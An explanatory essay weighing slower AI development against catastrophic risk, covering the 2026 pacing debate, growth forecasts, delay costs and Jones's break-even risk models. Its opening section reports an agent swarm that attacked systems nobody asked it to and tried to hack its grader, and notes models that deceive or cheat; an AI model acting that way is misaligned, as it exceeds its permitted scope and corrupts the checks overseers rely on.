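# Trading AI growth for safety: whether giving up some economic growth is a good way to reduce catastrophic AI risk

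## The argument and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence may make economies grow much faster. It may also cause a catastrophe, which here means an event caused by AI that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ends human control. Both prospects come from rapid gains in what AI systems can do, so some researchers and company heads have proposed trading somewhat less growth, or somewhat later growth, for a lower chance of catastrophe. Governments make similar trades when they require safer cars or cleaner power plants. The AI trade is much larger on both sides, since the growth may exceed anything in the historical record and the possible loss includes everyone.

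The idea became a public dispute in September 2026. Early that month, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a post, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of risking everyone's lives by racing toward self-improving superintelligence. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reprinted the post, which by then had 170 million views.

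A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. Amodei accepts that the incident did minimal damage, but he worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

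Amodei proposes "pacing", which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without halting them, in three steps. First, each frontier company (one that builds the most capable models) would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver for this, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

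When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models of that year were too weak to deceive or cheat in any way worth studying. Current models do both. He believes the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers used that time to advance alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). Without that work, the extra time would do little to reduce the risk.

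Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access, in a reply that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*. Elon Musk also agreed, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). In a later, longer statement, which Kanchwala describes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman distinguished pacing from stopping. He conceded that monitoring and safety cases (explicit arguments, drawn up before a training run, that the run is safe) have real costs, but judged pacing "well worth this cost." One benefit he named was continued confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). The public can grow more confident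 while the danger stays the same, but Altman presumably wants both confidence and safety, because he also called losing control of the future to AI unacceptable.

Others asked what China would do, and some, including Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why anyone should let a company that is winning a commercial race set the race's speed. People who accept the trade in principle also disagree about how much growth to give up for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in late November, called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable." Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* argued that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

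### The case for paying

"Well worth this cost" is a comparison of two quantities. Spelled out, the case for giving up growth needs four premises:

1. Slowing down, or adding safety work, costs a limited amount of output.
2. It lowers the chance of catastrophe.
3. That reduction is worth more than the output.
4. The party that pays can obtain the reduction even if others do not pay.

*C* is the value of the output given up, Δ*p* is the cut in the probability of catastrophe, and *V* is the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. Giving up the output makes sense if *C* is less than Δ*p* × *V*, or equivalently if Δ*p* is greater than *C*/*V*, the break-even cut in risk. Premise 4 determines which Δ*p* belongs in the formula. If one company slows down and its rivals do not, the cut may be much smaller than if the whole industry slowed down together, and it may even be negative.

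The economic cost of an AI slowdown is the difference between what chips, electricity and engineers produce in AI and what they would produce elsewhere. Companies' current spending on AI is the wrong measure of this cost because those resources would not sit idle without AI, as Yglesias (2026) points out in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* The cost could still be very large if AI is about to transform the economy.

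There is more disagreement about whether slower progress lowers the risk, even among people who favor slowing. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If Lifland is right, this would require a sacrifice several times larger than Amodei's "extra year or two" suggests, and a modest sacrifice would provide only part of the safety.

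Some advocates think premise 3 is hardly worth debating. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" next to the stakes of regulating it too little. That conclusion is easy to support if *V* is the whole human future, but harder to support if one counts mainly the people now alive, some of whom will die during the delay.

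The people closest to the work doubt that a company or country can slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

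### The case against paying

Amodei provides some of the best support for the case against trading growth for safety. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a two-year delay would leave some people to die of diseases that AI would otherwise have cured in time. Those deaths could not be reversed, even if the economy later made up the lost output. A delay would also postpone higher incomes, which is a serious loss for people who are poor now.

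Opponents also argue that the delay may do little for safety. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that safety depends on careful companies having a lead. The company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it. Extra monitoring and delays at risky moments cost money, he argues, and a company can afford them only while it is ahead and has some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and the industry as a whole would take more risks. Decker thinks the leaders should pay for safety all the time, but he objects to their pausing alone because it would use up the lead that lets them afford other safety measures.

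Another worry is that a pause might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment, which is sustained by its own momentum. Once investors are scared off, restarting will be hard, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter," a long slump in funding and progress. On this view, never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate existential risk, meaning a moderate chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Grace finds the fear of a permanent stop close to absurd. She argues that if the technology is as good as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. She compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out the fire you are burning in because you might never get warm again. The investment argument has some force against a pause of many years, but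 much less against the pacing Amodei proposes, under which companies would keep training and selling models.

### Three ways of paying

Arguments about "slowing down" often run together three different payments, which have different costs and buy different things.

A society can spend some of its output on safety, as when companies or governments hire evaluators, guard model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and monitor agents. An economy that produces 100 and spends 1 on safety every year has 99 left for other uses. If that 1 would otherwise have gone into consumption, AI progress and the growth rate need not change.

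A developer can instead keep its total computing power the same and move some of it from its products or capability research to safety. Safety researchers can then run more experiments, but customers get less service or the next model comes later. How much growth is lost depends on what the computing power was used for before. Taking it from a chatbot reduces present output somewhat, while taking it from capability research slows later growth.

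Developers can instead delay AI, which postpones everything it would have added to output. The more growth people expect from AI, the more output they should expect to lose from a delay. If output grows at 3 percent a year, shifting the whole path back by one year lowers output in every later year by about 3 percent. If AI has raised growth to 10 percent, the same shift lowers it by about 9 percent.

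In practice, developers can combine delay with safety work. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes a similar division in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He distinguishes safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). Money and computing power mostly support safety progress and risk evaluation. Delay is a form of restraint, and in his view the hard questions about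 restraint are whether it is feasible and desirable in practice, above all between countries.

### The economic terms

The **growth rate** is how fast output rises in a year, and the **level** is how much an economy produces. An economy that produces 100 and grows at 3 percent a year will produce 134.4 after ten years. If growth drops to 2 percent in the first year and then returns to 3, it will produce 133.1, and the level will stay about 1 percent lower than it would have been in every later year unless something makes up the loss. If growth stays at 2 percent for the whole decade, output will reach only 121.9. Giving up "a point of growth" can mean either the one-year drop or the decade-long one.

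**Expected value** is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $10, so cutting the chance of that loss from 5 percent to 4 percent is worth $10 to someone who cares only about averages.

**Discounting** gives future welfare less weight than present welfare, reducing it by a fixed percentage for each year until it arrives. At a discount rate of 2 percent, 100 units of welfare fifty years from now count as 37 today. The choice of rate matters a lot for catastrophe because most of what a catastrophe would destroy lies in the future. One unit of welfare a year, forever, is worth about 50 units today at a rate of 2 percent and about 1,000 at a rate of 0.1 percent. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore arrive at values of *V* in the formula above that differ by a factor of 20.

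**Curvature of utility**, which economists write as gamma, describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, they value the next dollar half as much as before if gamma is 1, and a quarter as much if gamma is 2. With a gamma of 2, the first doubling of consumption provides half of all the welfare that unlimited growth could add, so a society with that gamma has much less reason to risk its existence to become a hundred times richer.

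The **value of a statistical life** is the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. Suppose 100,000 people each pay 100 dollars to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay 10 million dollars and can expect one fewer death among them. US agencies use a figure of about that size. Using it doesn't require believing that 10 million dollars would compensate a person for dying.

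A **hazard** is the chance per month or year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a year means a 9.6 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years, slightly less than 10 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 percent probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. The mean was about 16 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. The median was 10 percent on a differently worded question, which asked about the same outcome resulting from humans failing to control advanced AI systems.

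Forecasters who specialize in the subject have tended to give higher estimates. In 2022, members of Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at about 25 percent, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, told The New York Times in 2024 that there was a 70 percent chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

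The estimates from September 2026 come from individuals. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, 10 percent is a hazard of just over 1 percent a year. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term but gave no number (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Decker sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. His claim conflicts more with Christiano's than with Hubinger's, because a hazard of zero for three years and 1.5 percent a year for the next seven also comes to 10 percent over the decade.

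More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favor slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This policy opinion reflects the benefits and drawbacks they expect from a slowdown, as well as how likely they think disaster is.

These figures describe different events over different periods, and there are good reasons to doubt all of them, but each sets an upper limit on Δ*p*. If the survey's median of 5 percent is right, the risk can fall by at most five percentage points. The limit is much higher at 70 percent, though someone who accepts that figure might still believe that a year of delay would reduce the risk by only one point.

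## What a lost point of growth costs

Estimates of *C*, the output given up, vary about as much as estimates of the risk. Sacrificing "a few points of growth" may mean giving up very little output or an enormous amount, depending on how long growth stays lower and how fast the economy would otherwise have grown.

### Growth rates, levels and delays

If an economy grows at 4 percent a year instead of 5 for five years, its output ends up 4.7 percent lower. If the lower rate lasts for thirty years, the loss is 25 percent.

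Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent, and a slowdown delays that increase by one year. The economy grows by 2 percent that year instead of 10, so its output from then on is 1.02/1.10 of what it would have been, or about 7 percent lower. (The earlier figure of 9 percent assumed no growth during the year.) An economy that started at 100 would produce 241 after ten years instead of 259. Seven percent of current US output, which is about $32 trillion, is more than $2 trillion a year, and the amount rises as the economy grows. The loss seems smaller when measured in time, because the delayed economy reaches every level of income about nine and a half months late.

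Whether an economy that delays AI ever catches up depends on what kind of technology AI is. Some inventions raise growth only while people are adopting them. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the example of the light bulb. Once everyone had one, output per hour stayed higher but stopped growing faster. Suppose AI is like that, and adds 2 percent of output each year for ten years, for a total of 20 percent. Starting a year late leaves output 2 points lower for ten years, which adds up to a fifth of one year's output. In the eleventh year the delayed economy also reaches the full 20 percent, and the gap closes.

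Some inventions, like the microscope, make it easier to invent other things. If AI speeds up research in this way, and each year's discoveries build on the last, a delay keeps the economy behind where it would have been for as long as the fast growth continues. The economy might still catch up if chipmakers and researchers kept working during the delay and AI then advanced faster than it otherwise would have. But people worried about safety want to avoid sudden jumps like this, so the pause that loses the least growth may be a dangerous one.

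### How much growth AI might bring

Amodei has said that AI could push growth to around 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent or more within a decade, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote all three forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* and think the timing is wrong. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

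Moll and Imas think the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, but they object that people who name a growth rate seldom work out how large the economy would become. Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would double an economy in fifteen years, which most people would find remarkable. At 16.6 percent, it would be ten times as large after fifteen years and a hundred times as large after thirty. Harford (2025) notes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that China, Japan and South Korea grew very fast for long periods. But those countries were catching up with richer ones, and none of the richest economies has done the same.

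Moll and Imas think double-digit growth will arrive soon only if five things happen. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI has to automate research and development so thoroughly that technological progress speeds up dramatically. Finally, AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. This last condition means that some safety work protects growth. If a swarm of agents did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as Amodei fears, the economy would lose output too.

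Moll and Imas have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win and still be wrong about Amodei's range, because most of it lies below 15 percent.

Other forecasts vary even more widely. Tom Cunningham (2025) has compiled forecasts for 2025 to 2035, which include an OECD estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 points of growth a year and an estimate of 30 points from the research group Epoch AI. The OECD figure dates from 2024, before AI systems did much of the work of building their successors. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. Surprisingly, all five groups had the same median forecast of 2.5 percent annual growth, compared with 2 percent in typical medium-run forecasts, even though the median respondent expected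 substantial advances in AI by 2030.

Investors seem to expect faster growth. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses AI firms' spending to infer the boom that would justify it. The five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on capital in 2025 and are estimated to spend $1.09 trillion in 2027. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the model links spending on this scale to a rise in average growth from 2 to 7 percent. Companies have overbuilt before, so the 7 percent figure is better evidence of their expectations than of future growth.

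### Why economists expect less than engineers

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to bottlenecks, which *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls "weak links." A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one. US income per person kept growing at roughly 2 percent a year over 150 years, even as electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

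Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a model. The economy performs many tasks, and total output *Y* depends on the output of each one:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …). When AI makes one task unlimited, that task's term in the sum falls to zero and the other terms remain. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so making it unlimited would remove about 2 percent of the sum and raise output by about 2 percent.

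Automating more of the economy has a larger effect, though perhaps less than expected. According to a summary on the blog Conversable Economist (2026) by the managing editor of the journal that published the article, Jones calculates that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. Jones offers the figure as an illustration, and it shouldn't be relied on heavily. The formula above also gives a 19 percent rise for unlimited output in half of all tasks if σ is 0.2, but total output doubles if σ is 0.5.

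Historical data give the model some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, task by task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. They also estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the later growth in US private-sector productivity would not have occurred. The weakest part of the evidence is the record of which tasks businesses automated and when. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they themselves call this measurement "heroic".

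When Jones and Tonetti run their model forward, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) argues that even this fast case, with growth of just 13 percent in 2040, is too slow. The blog predicts at least 30 percent by then because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. In Epoch AI's model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks.

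These results are closer than they look, because a short burst of very fast growth is possible even with weak links. With σ at 0.5, making 30 percent of tasks unlimited raises output by 43 percent. If that happened over two years, growth would be close to 20 percent a year, then fall back until machines took over more tasks. The two camps mainly disagree about how soon AI and robots will be able to do the remaining work. AI's recent record in mathematics and programming is weak evidence on that question, since much of the remaining work is physical or depends on organizations changing how they operate.

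If weak links do hold the economy back, slowing frontier AI development would reduce output by less than the length of the delay suggests. Businesses would still have years of work to do in adopting existing models, so a model that arrives a year late might delay output by much less than a year. Jones adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward while delaying its benefits. AI must take over nearly every link in the chain to raise growth a lot, but breaking one link can do great harm. For example, someone could use an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system.

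### Anthropic's scenarios

Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in September 2026. The paper models the US economy up to 2030 under three assumptions about how much cognitive work AI takes over. In the modest scenario, AI performs 4 percent of all tasks and GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12 percent of tasks and GDP is 8.3 percent higher. In the extreme scenario, AI performs nearly a third of tasks and GDP is 32 percent higher, with growth reaching 15 percent a year and unemployment nearly 12 percent (Brown, 2026, *How AI might reshape the economy*). Korinek and colleagues also surveyed US adults, whose median answers matched the substantial scenario.

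Amodei's 10 to 15 percent therefore appears only in his own company's extreme case. The scenarios also give a rough upper limit on what a slowdown could cost by 2030. If it eliminated every gain from AI, output that year would be 1.6, 7.7 or 24 percent lower, depending on the scenario. Pacing would give up only part of that. The limit might be too low because the model excludes advances in robotics. It also excludes, as Brown notes, recessions, financial turmoil and catastrophes caused by AI, and including those would make rapid progress look less attractive.

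For the years after 2030, the cost of a delay depends mostly on which growth forecast is right. The table shows how much lower output would be in every later year if a delay postponed a switch from 2 percent growth to a higher rate and the economy never caught up.

| Growth after the switch | Loss from a one-year delay | Loss from a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 4.5% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
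| 7% | 4.7% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 7.3% | 14.0% |
| 15% | 11.3% | 21.3% |
| 30% | 21.5% | 38.4% |

Amodei's "extra year or two" would thus reduce later output by 7 to 21 percent on his own forecast, and by 2 to 6 percent on that of Moll and Imas. He asks for the slowdown even though his forecast is one of those on which it is most expensive. But on that forecast, the people who bear the loss are also much richer. If growth of 10 percent a year starts two years late, the economy will still be more than twice its present size ten years from now.

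### What the investment boom adds now

A slowdown could also hurt the economy right away by ending the data center boom. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on building and equipping data centers at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of US GDP. That doesn't necessarily mean the economy would hardly be growing without the boom.

Furman used the Federal Reserve staff's large forecasting model to estimate what GDP would be without the part of the spending that exceeds its earlier trend. That part had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Without it, GDP would be only about 0.3 percent lower, mainly because the US imports about three-quarters of what the extra money buys, and producing those goods adds to other countries' output. The boom has also raised share prices, which makes households spend more. Including that raises the effect to about 0.6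 percent. Spread over the time since the boom began in mid-2024, these estimates work out to between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

The model leaves out productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are still small. If the construction boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

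Yglesias explains that simply subtracting data centers from GDP wrongly holds the rest of the economy fixed. Without data center construction, builders and electricians can work on other projects, and when AI companies borrow less, interest rates can fall and make housing cheaper to finance. Furman's figures fit this account. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and spending on new factories dropped by 22 percent over the past year. AI probably didn't cause all of that, but the economy was already near full employment, so data centers had to draw people and materials away from other uses.

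But workers and equipment take time to move, and a crash in share prices could do damage before they do. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that a $10 trillion fall in stock wealth would reduce consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. He doubts this would push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. Half of the wealth lost in 2008 was in housing, which affects spending much more than stock wealth does, and he hasn't seen the same fragile financing behind the AI boom.

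The economist Justin Wolfers writes in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026) that AI investment in the medium term amounts to "only a year or two of GDP growth," and that Americans should get more comfortable with losing that bet. His comparison draws on work by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who projects that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). At a normal growth rate of 2 percent, yearly output grows by that much in a little under two years. If every data center turned out to be worthless, Americans would have had roughly the same resources in each of those eight years as they had a year or two before it.

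That is a good answer to people who fear a bust, but it doesn't show that slowing down would cost little. Wolfers himself thinks the potential benefits and costs of AI are in the quadrillions of dollars. If he is right, most of *C* lies in the future.

### Who would bear the loss

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the share of income that goes to workers falls from 60 to 45 percent while GDP rises by about a third, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, takes this as evidence that a smaller share need not mean a smaller income. Nearly all the extra output, about $11 trillion a year by 2030, goes to the owners of capital, so they would lose most from a delay. Cognitive workers might even gain from one, since nearly one in five of them is unemployed in that scenario. But a government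 could tax the extra output and share it out, and then everyone would have something to lose from a delay.

GDP is an imperfect measure of these losses. Turner (2025) argues that AI will probably provide large benefits almost for free, as smartphones did, and that most of them won't be counted in GDP. He expects some other uses of AI to add nothing, such as rival companies targeting the same customers with ever more precise advertising. GDP also barely reflects the deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented.

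The poor may have the most at stake. Suppose a delay costs two people 7 percent of their income, and one lives on $80,000 a year while the other lives on $2,000. The richer person loses $5,600 and the poorer person loses $140. If gamma is 1, these losses reduce their welfare equally. If gamma is 2, the poorer person loses about forty times as much welfare. Amodei counts poverty reduction among the main benefits he expects from AI.

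It is uncertain how much of the growth would reach poor countries, because the data centers and the companies that own them are mostly elsewhere. China and South Korea grew quickly by adopting technology that richer countries already had. If frontier AI development slowed, poor countries could still do the same with existing AI models, which they have barely begun to use. But they would have to wait longer for new medicines, better crops and other discoveries that only more capable systems could make.

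## How large a risk faster growth could justify

If AI brings very fast growth, that growth might be worth some chance of extinction. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) calculated how large a chance, using two models in which an imaginary planner adds up everyone's welfare and decides whether to use AI. He had circulated the models a year earlier in a working paper (Jones, 2023). Jones's work on weak links suggests that growth may speed up slowly, but here he assumes 10 percent a year to give AI the benefit of the doubt. According to Stanford GSB Insights (2024), he warns that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

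### How long to leave the AI running

In the simpler model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* for as long as it runs, but each year it also brings a hazard δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses the number of years, *T*. Expected welfare is the probability of survival times the utility of the survivors:

*EU* = e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)) × *N*/ρ

Here *c*₀ is today's consumption per person, *u*(*c*) is the utility of a year spent consuming *c*, *N* is the population and ρ is the discount rate. Being dead has a utility of zero. Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so either everyone dies immediately or everyone enjoys the higher consumption forever.

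One more year of AI raises each person's consumption by *g* × *c*. That adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to their utility, where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little extra consumption. The same year brings a chance δ of losing *u*(*c*) altogether. The planner should stop when the gain equals the loss:

*g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) = δ × *u*(*c*)

Rearranging gives Jones's rule:

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

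*v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep running AI until *v* reaches *g*/δ, where *g* is the growth rate with AI and δ is the yearly existential risk from running it. Population and the discount rate don't affect this stopping point because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Jones estimates *v* from the value of a statistical life. If a 40-year-old American with 40 years left has a statistical life worth $10 million, each remaining year is worth $250,000. Dividing that by average consumption of about $40,000 gives a *v* of about 6 today. With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, *g*/δ is 10, so AI should run until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

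How long that takes depends on gamma, because the faster extra dollars lose their value as people get richer, the faster *v* rises. If today's consumption is 1 and gamma is 1 (log utility), *v* equals 6 + ln *c*, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. If gamma is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher.

| Gamma | Consumption when AI stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total chance of extinction |
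|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in order to multiply consumption by 55, which is roughly the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today.

If the hazard is 2 percent instead of 1, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever gamma is. The break-even hazard is *g*/6, or about 1.7 percent a year for growth of 10 percent and 0.75 percent for growth of 4.5 percent. Jones says he made up his hazards of 1 and 2 percent to illustrate the trade-off. Evan Hubinger's estimate works out to a hazard of just over 1 percent a year, which would be acceptable under Amodei's growth forecast but too high under Moll and Imas's.

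This rule allows too much risk because it assumes that the economy wouldn't grow at all without AI. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), the economist Tom Houlden instead let consumption grow at 2 percent without AI and spread the risk over time. With gamma just above 1, the best length of time to run AI fell from 37 years to 15, and in some other cases the planner no longer used AI at all. With gamma at 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, the break-even hazard for 10 percent growth falls from 1.7 percent a year to about 0.6 percent. It falls because ordinary growth would make people much richer anyway, so AI adds less, and because extinction would destroy the gains from ordinary growth too.

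### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

When gamma is 2, the utility of a year in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. At today's consumption, utility is 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5 and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, but no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Economists call such a utility function bounded. If people could choose only between today's consumption forever and a gamble on infinite consumption, they should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, because a 6/7 chance of a utility of 7 is worth 6.

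Utility has no ceiling when gamma is 1 or less. Infinite consumption then has infinite value, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing, and most economists who work with such functions use a gamma above 1.

In his richer model, which I will call the adoption model, the planner decides once whether the world adopts AI. Adoption brings an immediate, one-time chance of extinction. If the world never adopts AI, consumption keeps growing at 2 percent.

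Without AI, 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The planner discounts future welfare at 2 percent a year, and half of that discount accounts for those deaths.

The break-even risk is the chance of extinction at which adopting and not adopting give equal expected welfare:

break-even risk = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if humanity survives)

With gamma at 2, total discounted welfare is 325 units without AI and 341.7 units with growth of 10 percent, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. With infinite consumption from the first day, welfare is 350 units and the break-even risk is 7.1 percent. That is half of one in seven, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the same utility ceiling. With gamma at 3, the break-even risk is 1.9 percent for growth of 10 percent and 2.6 percent for infinite consumption.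 Jones told Stanford GSB Insights that growth of 10 percent would be "just as good as a singularity," which is nearly true when utility is bounded.

If gamma is 2, growth of 4.5 percent would justify a risk of up to 2.9 percent. That is more than half the risk that 10 percent growth would justify, so the dispute between economists and engineers over growth rates matters less here than it does for the cost of a delay. The value of gamma matters more than the growth rate. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), gives 1.5 as a typical measured value, and at that value 10 percent growth would justify a risk of up to 10.3 percent.

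The ceiling may not be fixed. Houlden reports an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that new products can raise it, since someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine or electronics. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, and ordinary progress left it at 7, the break-even risk for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1 to 18.8 percent. Ordinary progress would presumably raise the ceiling too, which would bring the break-even risk below 18.8 percent.

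### What longer lives are worth

An AI that can make the economy grow at 10 percent a year would probably also cure diseases. Jones therefore considers an AI that cuts mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. This changes his results far more than infinite wealth does. The table shows the break-even risks.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
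|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

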